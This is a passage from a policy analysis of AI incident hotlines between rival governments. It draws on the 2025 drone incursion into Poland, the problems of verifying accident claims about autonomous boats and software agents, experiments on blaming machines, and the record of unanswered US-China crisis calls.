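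Belarus, Russia's ally, used existing military channels to warn Poland that the drones were coming, according to Jamestown Foundation's *Belarus and Poland Share Military Information Despite Worsening Political Relations*. Only a day earlier, Poland had announced that it would close the border with Belarus during a Russian-Belarusian military exercise. General Wiesław Kukuła, Poland's most senior officer, confirmed that the warning had helped. "We did not reject it," he said in Polskie Radio's *Army chief says Belarus warned Poland of incoming drones during Russian airstrike* (2025). Poland sent back data on drones heading for Belarus.

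Poland could use the warning without trusting Belarus, because Polish forces could look for the drones themselves. It was harder to check the Belarusian Defence Ministry's explanation that electronic jamming by both Russia and Ukraine had sent the drones off course (Beshenkovichi District Executive Committee, *Belarus notifies Poland, Lithuania about incoming drones this night*, 2025).

| Claim | Made by | What others could check | Response |
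|---|---|---|---|
| Drones are heading for Poland | Belarus | Radar | Poland used the warning |
| Jamming sent them off course | Belarus | Flight paths and navigation equipment, which pointed both ways | Poland rejected it; Western officials disagreed |
| Russia had no targets in Poland | Russia | Almost nothing without Russia's orders | Poland rejected it; Washington was unsure |
| The drones could not have flown that far | Russia | Debris, fuel tanks, tracking data | The evidence contradicted it |
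| Ukraine launched them | Russian state media | Debris, tracking data | Poland rejected it |

Russia weakened its own case by making a claim about range that outsiders could test. Its Defence Ministry gave the drones' maximum range as 700 kilometres, and its UN representative told the Security Council that they could not have reached Poland (United Nations' *Poland Airspace Breach Sparks Security Council Emergency Meeting as Allies Vow Defense*). But Militarnyi's *Russia Equipped Drones for Poland Incursion With Extra Fuel Tanks* reported, citing a Ukrainian analyst, that the drones that crashed in Poland had an extra fuel tank in the nose. An expert quoted in Demagog's *Foreign drones over Poland. Where did they come from and why?* said that observers had tracked almost all of their flight paths, starting in Russia. The extra fuel shows that Russia's denial was unreliable on range, but it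 does not prove that Russia was aiming at Poland, since it would also help a drone circle over western Ukraine.

Moscow and its supporters also offered explanations that could not all be true. *Weaken, divide and deter* (2025), an analysis by the Warsaw research centre OSW, reports that a Russian diplomat in Warsaw said there was no evidence that the drones were Russian, while state media suggested that Ukraine had launched them to draw Poland into the war. The *Statement by the Polish Foreign Minister's Advisory Council for Resilience* pointed to such contradictions and treated the claim that the drones had strayed as disinformation. This was too sweeping, because a government can lie about who owns a drone that really did stray.

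Poland's main argument for a deliberate attack was the number of drones. Foreign Minister Radosław Sikorski said that one or two might have been a malfunction but that it "defies imagination" for 19 to cross by accident (Associated Press in Newsday, 2025). This argument would be persuasive if each drone had strayed independently. However, *Intel officials are split on whether Russia deliberately flew drones into Poland*, by Lillis, Khurshudyan and Bertrand, explains that operators often program drones in bulk, so 19 or 20 drones that met the same jamming might respond in the same way. The argument would be weaker still for a fleet of AI-controlled boats, because one bad software update could send all of them off course.

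The technical evidence was mixed. A senior Western intelligence official told Lillis and colleagues that the flight pattern suggested the drones were lost and trying to recover a satellite signal. Thomas Withington, a specialist in electronic warfare, told the Associated Press that a jammed drone would normally land or turn back. He said that drones using their internal navigation could have flown so deep into Poland only on a programmed mission. A Ukrainian official had never seen such large deviations in more than three years of war.

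Outsiders could not be sure whether the drones were armed. Early reports described many of them as unarmed dummies, which would fit either an accident or a test of Polish defences that was designed to avoid casualties. A Polish general later said that even the decoys carried explosives, according to Euromaidan Press' *Poland revises drone threat assessment*.

A week after the incursion, one senior US military official put the odds that it was intentional at "50-50". The intelligence official leaned toward an accident, partly because Belarus had given a warning and Russia had denied having targets in Poland. "Usually if the Russians intended something like this, they don't talk about it," the official said. Samuel Bendett, an expert on Russian military technology, thought Moscow might have used the warning to help make an intentional incursion look unintentional. In the formula, their views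 correspond to different values of b for the same messages, because the intelligence official thought an attacker would probably have kept quiet, while Bendett thought an attacker might well have talked.

Poland's government was sure that the drones had entered its airspace on purpose. Sikorski (2025), in *Statement by Deputy Prime Minister Sikorski on the violation of Polish airspace*, cited an assessment by Polish and NATO air forces that the drones had been "deliberately targeted". General Alexus Grynkewich, NATO's military commander in Europe, said that the alliance did not yet know. The Star's *Poland says Russian drone attack was 'no mistake' after Trump comments* (2025) reported that President Trump had suggested it might have been a mistake, and that Prime Minister Donald Tusk replied, "But it wasn't. And we know it." In Kyiv Independent's *US not sure Russia deliberately launched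 drones into Poland, Rubio says*, Secretary of State Marco Rubio said that Russia had certainly launched the drones on purpose, but that it was unclear whether Russia had meant them to enter Poland.

A year later there was still no public answer. On 8 October 2026 prosecutors in Lublin announced that they had ended their investigation without identifying the people responsible (Prokuratura Okręgowa w Lublinie's *Aktualności Prokuratury Okręgowej* (2026)). They classified most of the file. UA.News' *Poland closes Russian drone incursion investigation* reports that the count had by then grown to more than 30 drones, which had fallen in 27 places. Some carried Polish SIM cards, which could mean that somebody expected the drones to use Polish phone networks, but investigators have not explained how the cards got there.

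Russia offered to consult Poland's Defence Ministry, but it could easily have made that offer even if it was lying. It could also have shared the routes it had programmed into the drones, which Polish investigators could have compared with any data that survived in the wreckage. Sharing the routes would have revealed how Russia planned its attacks on Ukraine, so it might have refused even if it was telling the truth.

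### Software that looks the same from outside

Military AI is hard to tell from civilian AI, and platforms that use it are hard to tell from those that do not. Kahl, in his reply to Sisson, calls this a "double-distinguishability problem". Both difficulties make it harder to check a rival's claim that an incident was an accident.

If Beijing says that an agent found in the American power grid escaped from a private company's test environment, American investigators may find an identical agent on the company's computers. They still would not know who had used it, since an army could run the same software or ask the company to run it. They could also find the faulty setting that let the agent out, but the setting would look the same if somebody had changed it on purpose.

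Inspectors could examine a patrol boat's engine, radio and any weapons and still not know whether a program or a person had been steering. To find out, they would need the software and the radio records. The navy that operates the boat could also install autonomous steering after the incident and present it as the cause.

More access would help both investigators and spies. Kahl proposes exchanging testing documents without code. This might persuade China that the US Navy tests its boats seriously, but it could not establish why a boat changed course in a particular incident.

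Sun Chenghao wants crisis channels to include technical checks, and suggests stronger verification procedures, combining data from different kinds of sensors, and arrangements for the two sides to build a shared picture of events. The easiest checks would be those the recipient could make alone. If the Americans reported that the boat's steering had jammed to the left, Chinese radar operators could watch for a right turn. The Americans would not have to reveal any code, and if their report were false, they would have to keep the boat from turning right to avoid exposing the lie.

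Sun also proposes that governments log AI errors by type and regularly assess cases where a system's decisions differed sharply from what its operators expected. If governments shared some of these records before a crisis, they could better estimate p, the chance of an accident. A Chinese officer who knew that this type of boat had lost control six times in the past year would find a seventh failure easier to believe. However, China would also learn from the records how unreliable the boats were, and a government that wanted an excuse for future incidents could exaggerate its failures.

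### Proving that a person was in control

Trump and Xi's understanding of November 2026 about human involvement in military decisions raises a related problem, because somebody has to show that the involvement was real. Sun argues that asserting human control is not enough. He writes that in many systems that nominally have a person in or on the loop, that person gives only formal approval and has little real chance to intervene.

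An officer's signature on an approval would show that someone approved the action, but not how carefully. Better evidence would include how long officers spent on each decision, what information they had, how often they refused and whether they could still stop the system afterwards. Few people would say an officer was in control if they approved all 200 recommended targets after four seconds on each. But a government could stage these records too, by giving the officer some obviously bad recommendations to refuse. Sharing the records would also reveal to a rival how quickly its opponent could act in a war.

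A state that claims its autonomous system caused an incident by accident has to prove that no person ordered what happened. An official log that shows no order is weak evidence, since a commander who wanted to hide an order could give it by telephone.

Strong human control can make a true accident claim less believable. Suppose the US Navy convinces China that US boats cannot fire unless an officer enters a code. This lock should reduce accidental shots, but if a boat does fire, Chinese officers will conclude that an American entered the code, and the Navy will struggle to persuade them that the lock failed. It would help if the Navy had told China in advance how the lock could fail.

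### Whether accepting excuses invites attacks

If a government accepts one accident claim, its rival may learn that it can attack, blame a machine and avoid retaliation. OSW's analysis of the Polish incursion supports this worry. OSW argues that Russia had repeatedly tested its neighbours' airspace and took their restraint as fear of escalation. It expected further provocations unless the West responded firmly and together.

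An excuse can also be useful without convincing everyone. Warsaw did not believe the claim that the drones had strayed, but Trump was willing to consider it, which led to a public disagreement between Poland and its most powerful ally. Jamestown Foundation's *Moscow Downplays Drone Incursion on Poland* considers an accident unlikely so close to the start of the military exercise in Belarus, but concedes that nobody can disprove the claim.

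A state can respond to the danger an incident posed without deciding whether it was intentional. NATO Secretary General Mark Rutte called the incursion reckless whether or not Russia had meant it. On 12 September, the alliance announced Eastern Sentry, a mission to strengthen air defences along its eastern flank, while its officials still disagreed about what Russia had intended.

A calculation, again with invented numbers, shows why this could work. Suppose an attacker gains 10 from a disguised attack and loses 40 if its excuse is rejected. If victims accept the excuse nine times out of ten, the average loss is 4, and the attack is worthwhile. Now suppose the victim also responds to every incident in a way that makes the attacker lose another 8, such as improving its defences or demanding compensation. The average loss rises to 12, and the attack is no longer worthwhile, even though the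 victim is just as willing to believe the excuse.

Honest owners would also incur the penalty of 8, which would give them a reason to prevent accidents but also a reason to hide them. Exempting owners who report promptly from sanctions would weaken the reason to hide accidents, and those owners could still pay for the damage and repairs. NATO's measures did not immediately stop incursions either, as three Russian fighter jets entered Estonian airspace later that month.

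The victim can also accept an excuse on conditions. If the Americans blame a steering fault, China can ask them to keep boats of that type in port until they have fixed the fault, and to explain the repair at the next meeting. If the Americans blamed the same fault for a second boat's behavior a month later, that would discredit their explanation, because either they had not made the repair or the fault had never been the cause.

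Refusing to have a channel would not stop a rival from using an accident as an excuse. Russia made its denials through press statements, its embassy and the Security Council. A channel with a standard form would at least require a government to commit to particular facts before it knew what the other side could disprove.

### Experiments on blame for machine errors

Much of the evidence suggests that people judge machines harshly, which would make blaming a machine a less attractive excuse. Most of the evidence comes from accidents involving self-driving cars.

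*Public perception of autonomous vehicle capability determines judgment of blame and trust* compared identical accidents involving autonomous and human-driven vehicles. In five of six scenarios, participants blamed the autonomous vehicle more and trusted it less. The result reversed sharply in the sixth, and a follow-up experiment linked this to how capable people thought the vehicle was. Awad and Lagnado's experiment with 2,647 participants also found more blame for autonomous vehicles than for human drivers, but only under some conditions.

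The same tendency appears outside traffic accidents, but not everywhere. *Blaming Humans and Machines* (2023) reviews earlier research in which people blamed highly autonomous systems more than those that relied on human input. In a study of bail decisions, however, participants blamed AI and human decision-makers about equally.

People may also hold the user responsible. Zhai's *Not in Control, but Liable?* found that participants in China and South Korea assigned responsibility to the occupants of fully automated cars that caused harm. Participants expected the occupants to have foreseen what could happen when they chose to use such a car, though they did not think the occupants had more control over the driving. People could apply the same reasoning to a navy that sends an autonomous boat into disputed waters.

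These experiments mostly compare a machine's mistake with a person's mistake, whereas a government facing a possible attack has to compare a mistake with an order. People could blame a navy severely for using an unreliable boat and still oppose retaliation because nobody meant any harm. The participants also knew that they were judging an accident.

For *The political viability of AI on the battlefield*, Zwald, Kennedy and Ozer (2025) ran three survey experiments with a representative sample of the US public. They varied how autonomous a weapon was and asked how much blame its drone operators deserved when a mistake killed civilians. A test of an incident channel would have to leave participants unsure whether there had been a mistake. Researchers could give them a rival government's explanation, with or without logs or a working stop code, and ask whether they would retaliate.

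## Whether the other side answers

A clear, correctly signed and easily checked warning can still fail if nobody on the other side will talk. Chinese commanders took a call from the Pentagon in the autumn of 2020, when they feared an American attack, but refused one in February 2023, hours after an American fighter shot down a Chinese balloon.

### Calls between Washington and Beijing

In all seven cases below, the Americans did the calling.

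| Incident | Who called | Reply | What followed |
|---|---|---|---|
| May 1999: US aircraft bomb the Chinese embassy in Belgrade | President Bill Clinton asked to speak to President Jiang Zemin | After 6 days | Clinton apologized by phone, but China had already suspended military exchanges |
| April 2001: US and Chinese aircraft collide near Hainan | The US ambassador called the Foreign Ministry | After about half a day | China released the American crew after 11 days |
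| December 2016: a Chinese vessel seizes a US underwater drone | US sailors radioed the vessel | Acknowledged, then ignored | China returned the drone five days later |
| Autumn 2020: China fears an American attack | General Mark Milley called General Li Zuocheng on the DTL | Li took the call | No clash |
| January 2021: rioters attack the US Capitol | Milley called Li | Li took the call | No clash |
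| August 2022: Nancy Pelosi visits Taiwan | Milley and Defense Secretary Lloyd Austin called their counterparts | None | China cancelled military talks |
| February 2023: the US shoots down a Chinese balloon | Austin called Defence Minister Wei Fenghe on the DTL | Refused | The dispute continued in public |

The leaders' link was about a year old when the embassy bombing killed three Chinese citizens. Clinton wanted to tell Jiang that the bombing was a mistake and to ask for help with the crowds that had trapped the US ambassador in his embassy in Beijing. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Hotline Between China, U.S. Runs Cold in Crisis* (1999), the link went unused, although Jiang spoke by hotline that Monday with the Russian president, Boris Yeltsin. Clinton sent a letter on 9 May. *Chinese and U.S. Presidents Held Phone Conference* (2000), from China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, records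 that he and Jiang talked on the night of 14 May. By then China had postponed arms control talks and suspended a human rights dialogue.

Accounts of the 2001 collision disagree about who called, on which line, and how long the Americans waited. Separating the calls resolves much of the disagreement. Ambassador Joseph Prueher, a retired admiral, began trying to reach the Foreign Ministry on the morning of Sunday, 1 April. Darryl Johnson, then a State Department official, recalled in an oral history published by ADST (2016) that the ministry received Prueher at 7 p.m. Prueher told The Wire China (2026) that the ministry called him in at about 9 p.m. The Los Angeles Times' *Talks Nearly Out of Control in Early Hours* (2001) gave the delay as almost half a day, which fits either time. In the second part of The Wire China's oral history, Jim Moriarty, the embassy's political counsellor, remembered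 three days without a response. But Johnson places him at the Sunday meeting, so Moriarty probably meant three days without a useful answer.

Accounts conflict on whether President George W. Bush tried to call Jiang. His memoir describes around 12 attempts over "several agonizing days", according to The Wire China's *What happens when communication channels between the presidents of the two most* (2021). Newsweek reported at the time, as relayed by Digital Journal, that Bush and his aides had discussed using the hotline and thought it premature. Later that month, Cole (2001), in *China*, reported that Bush credited the crew's release to his decision not to phone Jiang. Bush could have held off on the first evening and tried later, but Cole's version would still contradict the memoir. Dennis Wilder, who led the CIA's analysis of China, supports the memoir, recalling the White House's frustration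 that neither Jiang nor his foreign and defence ministers would come to the phone. The firmest figure is therefore the ambassador's half-day wait, though he was using an ordinary diplomatic route and the DTL did not yet exist.

Once the two sides were talking, they argued for two days about whose fault the collision was. Prueher then got permission to drop the question. The crew went home after he signed a letter saying the United States was sorry for the Chinese pilot's death and sorry that the base had not received the American plane's distress call.

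The 2020 and 2021 calls went much better. Milley reportedly told Li, "If we're going to attack, I'm going to call you ahead of time." Kevin Chen writes in a commentary for RSIS, a school of international studies in Singapore, that the two generals talked for more than an hour in January 2021. He adds that Clinton used the leaders' link in 1998 to ask Jiang to help dissuade Pakistan from testing nuclear weapons, and that the hotlines have reportedly carried greetings on Chinese holidays.

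The balloon case resembles the runaway patrol boat with the roles reversed. China owned an uncrewed craft over another country's territory and said publicly that it was a civilian airship the wind had blown off course. Chen writes that Beijing did not answer American diplomats' first questions and then shared information slowly, evidently because it did not think the balloon mattered much. After the shootdown, China's Defence Ministry said it had refused Austin's call because the United States had "not created the proper atmosphere" (Fortune, 2023). President Joe Biden also asked for contact many times, according to Wilder, but never spoke to President Xi Jinping during the incident.

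### Calls between other rivals

Washington and Moscow used their hotline dozens of times during the Cold War, according to Freeman and McFarland. In 1983 Defense Secretary Caspar Weinberger called it "invaluable in major crises". But an answer did not always change much. Ruhl lists the Soviet invasion of Afghanistan among the crises that leaders used the line to try to calm, and Soviet troops stayed in the country for nine years.

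The United States and Russia have kept talking even when relations were very bad. On 31 October 2016, the Obama administration used the cyber link between the Nuclear Risk Reduction Centers to warn Moscow against interfering in the presidential election, which was eight days away. Russia received the warning but denied interfering, so the exchange did not establish who was responsible.

On 14 March 2023 a Russian fighter collided with an American MQ-9 drone over the Black Sea, and the drone crashed. The next day the US defence secretary, Lloyd Austin, spoke to his Russian counterpart, Sergei Shoigu, and General Mark Milley, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, spoke to the head of the Russian armed forces. These calls took place even though Russia denied that its aircraft had touched the drone, was at war with a country that the United States was arming, and had suspended its participation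 in New START three weeks earlier. By contrast, Austin had failed to get through to Beijing five weeks before his call with Shoigu.

India and Pakistan have a military line that their officers use even when nothing is wrong. It connects the two countries' directors general of military operations (DGMOs), at army headquarters in New Delhi and Rawalpindi. According to Business Today's *Inside the India-Pakistan DGMO hotline* (2025), staff hold scheduled calls every week, typically on Tuesdays, and have used the line several times a day in periods of high tension such as May 2025, when the two countries fought for several days. The directors spoke on Saturday, 10 May, to reinforce a ceasefire and discuss troop deployments, and were due to speak again on the Monday. Years of weekly calls had not prevented the fighting, but officers had a working line for arranging an end to it once both governments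 wanted to stop.

### Explanations for Beijing's silence

The title of Freeman and McFarland's article, *Seatbelts for Speeders*, refers to a Chinese objection to hotlines. Chinese leaders think a reliable hotline would embolden American forces to take more risks near China, much as a seatbelt may lead a driver to speed, and would make their presence there look legitimate.

Chinese officials have complained about American reconnaissance flights for decades. Tang Jiaxuan, foreign minister at the time of the 2001 collision, wrote in his memoirs that it "seemed accidental, but actually it had a certain inevitability to it". American flights had become more frequent and had come closer to China's territorial waters since the second half of 2000, and Beijing had repeatedly asked Washington to stop them. Tang also objected that the flights resumed almost immediately after the crew's release, according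 to a summary published with the translation of his account, though Admiral Dennis Blair, who commanded US forces in the Pacific, remembered a pause of a couple of months. In 2014, after another dangerous encounter in the air, General Fan Changlong told the US national security adviser that America "should reduce and ultimately stop" such missions (Los Angeles Times, *After spat over spy plane, China tells U.S. to stop reconnaissance*, 2014). These officials want to prevent collisions by keeping American aircraft away. Beijing reasons the same way about the whole relationship, and blames instability on Washington's failure to accept China's political system and respect its "core interests".

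Not every Chinese expert sees the flights this way. Shen Dingli, then at Fudan University, told The Wire China that international law prohibited neither the American reconnaissance nor the Chinese interception, and that surely neither side had collided on purpose.

Crises can also be useful to a government. Freeman and McFarland find that Chinese strategists describe them as chances to show resolve and gain negotiating leverage. A government that answers at once may lose some of that leverage. Chen finds similar advice in a 2020 Chinese military text, which suggests that China should use a crisis for political ends when it cannot avoid one.

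Unequal power may also make China less willing to answer. Hu Bo of Peking University argues that China cannot be as open as the United States because it is militarily weaker, whereas the United States and the Soviet Union were balanced. Wu Riqiang of Tsinghua University says that Beijing prioritizes building up its ability to retaliate, and keeping it secret, over reassurance. Washington and Moscow both had a reason to answer because each feared a surprise attack by the other.

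The last explanation is that no Chinese official may speak until the top leadership has decided what to say. The Hainan crisis is a detailed example. The Foreign Ministry had no equivalent of the State Department's 24-hour operations centre, and Johnson later heard that most senior leaders had been out of town planting trees for Arbor Day. Blair learned at a seminar in Beijing that the leadership had received five different reports from Hainan, including separate ones from the navy, the army and the Communist Party. Chinese participants told him that officials had not worked out what to do. When Jiang left for Latin America a few days later, the talks almost stopped. Wilder says Chinese contacts have told him that leaders cannot take such calls because "our system does not allow for that kind of free play".

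Hierarchy cannot fully explain the silences, since the same system connected Jiang to Yeltsin two days after the embassy bombing. Not every silence is a tactic either, because five conflicting reports would slow down any government. For an AI channel, the two governments can agree in advance on what a duty officer may say, which would help when officials are silent because they lack permission, but no procedure will help if leaders are silent because they want American forces to feel less safe near China.

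The second problem would affect the runaway patrol boat most. Beijing objects to the boat's presence, and a call to report a malfunction would be the kind of safety measure it dislikes. An American company's agent loose in a Chinese hospital network has nothing to do with naval patrols, so Beijing would have less reason to refuse to talk in protest. It might still respond slowly. Lonergan (2026), in *Can Washington and China Build Confidence Around AI and Stability?*, notes that China sees AI as a risk to the regime and the party as well as to international security, so even a technical incident would tend to go up to senior leaders.

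### Accidents and political quarrels

The cases from 1999 and 2001 suggest that calls on an AI channel might go unanswered after an accident, just as Beijing has ignored calls during political quarrels such as the one over Pelosi's visit. The United States described both incidents as accidents, and Blair was convinced that the collision had surprised the Chinese as much as the Americans. But Chinese citizens had died each time, and the leadership had to deal with an angry public before it could be seen settling anything with Washington. Wilder thought that Jiang needed a period of mourning for the pilot, but could not tell an impatient White House how long it would last.

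The Chinese crew that took the underwater drone in 2016 ignored the American messages, even though nobody had died. But the crew had taken the drone deliberately, and the Americans were asking for it back. The messages contained nothing that Beijing urgently needed to know. In 2020, Chinese commanders badly wanted to know whether the United States was about to attack, and Milley could tell them. Freeman and McFarland draw a similar contrast between Milley's call and the one about the balloon.

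What the caller can offer may therefore predict an answer better than whether the incident was an accident. A Chinese commander watching an armed boat approach would want to hear that nobody had ordered the approach. After a collision, the same explanation would sound like an excuse, and Beijing might want an apology first. This is another reason to report a stray system early. However, none of the seven cases involved a warning about an accident that had not yet done harm, so the most promising use of an AI channel is untested.

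The record is worse for questions. American officials asked Beijing about the crew in 2001, the drone in 2016 and the balloon in 2023, and got slow answers or none. The same might happen if the United States found an unidentified agent in its power grid and asked Beijing whose it was. Beijing would be more likely to answer if the question came with useful information, such as a list of addresses that Chinese technicians could check against attacks on their own networks.

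### Ways to get an answer

Elmgren and Koh, and Kelly and colleagues, recommend using the lines regularly. The best evidence for this comes from the India-Pakistan line and the Nuclear Risk Reduction Centers. Regular calls make it easier to find the right officer and more routine for that officer to answer. But a government can also cancel them to show displeasure, as Beijing has often done by suspending routine contacts, so the exchanges should be dull enough that cancelling them would attract little attention. An automatic test message every few hours would serve this purpose better than a monthly meeting between officials.

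A closer look at the crises of 1999 and 2001 makes the case for civilian hosts look weaker. In 1999 Beijing suspended the human rights dialogue, a non-military contact. In 2001 Prueher was calling a civilian ministry, which eventually promised access to the crew, but the officers on Hainan made American diplomats wait until late the next evening. Johnson concluded that the Foreign Ministry's commitments did not necessarily bind the Defence Ministry. A civilian agency could probably speak for a Chinese AI company that it regulates but could not promise that a warship would hold fire.

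Xiao (2026), in *Beijing and Washington Can Build AI Safety Despite Mutual Distrust*, suggests starting smaller, with emergency contact points in the relevant agencies that could grow into something more formal. Xiao notes that companies and universities have most of the expertise on advanced AI, while governments have the authority to manage a crisis. A contact point would need a quick way to reach both.

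Unofficial contacts have worked well as a supplement to official channels. They helped prepare the way for the 2020 call. In 2001, when Prueher thought the Foreign Ministry was not passing on his views accurately, he used a banker and a party official who were close to Jiang. He had met both for tea before the crisis, on the advice of a Jiang aide. He called them the "capillaries", as opposed to the main arteries. Such relationships take years to build. In a Georgetown University podcast, Prueher was asked whether he could simply phone a Chinese officer when he commanded US forces in the Pacific in the late 1990s. He called it a "work in progress".

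Unofficial contacts are better at preparing officials for a call than at replacing it, because a retired general cannot certify within ten minutes that a boat has malfunctioned. These contacts are also becoming rarer. Xiao says that Chinese and American researchers have fewer chances to meet, and that some worry a technical discussion could make future travel harder. Freeman and McFarland regret the hollowing out of the Wilson Center and the US Institute of Peace, where both used to work. They also propose low-profile official talks, like those Washington and Beijing kept up from the 1950s without recognizing each other, and a nonpartisan American coordinator who would stay in the job from one president to the next.

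The meetings under the 1998 maritime agreement have been easy to interrupt. In 2020 the Chinese delegation did not show up after a disagreement about the agenda, and the break over Taiwan lasted from 2022 to 2024. The meetings are no use for an urgent warning, but they can help after an accident. In 2001 Deputy Secretary of State Richard Armitage proposed, in a secret letter to Beijing, reviving a little-known commission on maritime accidents to investigate the collision.

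### Objections to having a channel

Even if Beijing answered every call, a channel could leak intelligence by revealing how a boat fails or how a government detects intruders. Paul Triolo, in VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel*, thinks that whether the channel lasts through periods of tension would depend on how well the two sides protect sensitive information. The best way to limit the risk is to keep the first warning short, and a voluntary channel lets each government decide whether to share more. The risk is greater for software than for boats, and it probably concerns Beijing more than Washington, given Wu's account of Chinese secrecy.

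American sceptics also fear that China would demand concessions for setting up the channel or keeping it open. Elmgren and Koh expect shared worry about accidents to prevent this, and note that Xi has recently singled out "technological loss of control" as a concern. Xiao does ask Washington to avoid new sanctions just before a dialogue, which a sceptic could fairly call a concession. But Beijing can make demands without a channel, as it did in 2001, when it wanted an apology, compensation and a promise that such incidents would never happen again. According to Shen, the United States refused all three, though it agreed to pay for the crew's room and board. Washington could likewise refuse any demands China attached to an AI channel, and would lose only the channel by doing so.

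The best-supported objection to these lines is that they can give false comfort. Officials who believe they have a working line may take risks they would otherwise avoid, or assume that their messages have reached the right people. A few weeks before the 2001 collision, Blair had the US defence attaché warn the Chinese military that its pilots were flying dangerously close. The attaché delivered the warning, but Blair never found out whether it went any further. Lonergan points out that the new US-China arrangements have no means of enforcement or verification.

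An unanswered call can also do harm by itself. During the Hainan crisis, the White House asked the CIA whether Beijing was testing a new president, and Beijing's silence did not ease such suspicions. A caller who had been promised an answer might be even more alarmed.

Freeman and McFarland propose keeping the lines but no longer relying on them. The US Navy would plan for cases where its boats fail and Beijing does not answer. It would give the boats a way to stop themselves and have a nearby crew ready to radio the Chinese ships directly. The two governments could also agree to read nothing into a missing reply for the first day, so that neither mistakes bureaucratic delay for hostility.

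### Measuring whether a line works

It is hard to tell how much difference hotlines make because, as Ruhl notes, most crisis messages are classified and nobody can rerun history without the hotline. The public record is also a biased sample. Officials complain to reporters when Beijing refuses a call, but a successful call may stay secret until someone publishes an account of it. If Chinese and American officers had quietly settled a dozen incidents over the DTL, the seven cases above would not reflect that.

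The outcomes are also little help in judging the value of these calls, because none of the seven incidents led to war, whether or not anyone answered. A sceptic could conclude that the calls were unnecessary, and a supporter that the two countries were lucky. The effect of a call is also hard to separate from the effects of other events. Milley's reassurance in 2020 may have calmed Chinese commanders, or they may have calmed down when the election passed without an attack.

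Governments could at least measure the parts they control. They could time how long each test message takes to reach someone who can act on it, and compare that with the ten minutes or so they might have to respond to a stray boat. Officers will do better if they know a test is coming, so the two sides would need to agree to some unannounced tests, including on a Sunday morning in Beijing.
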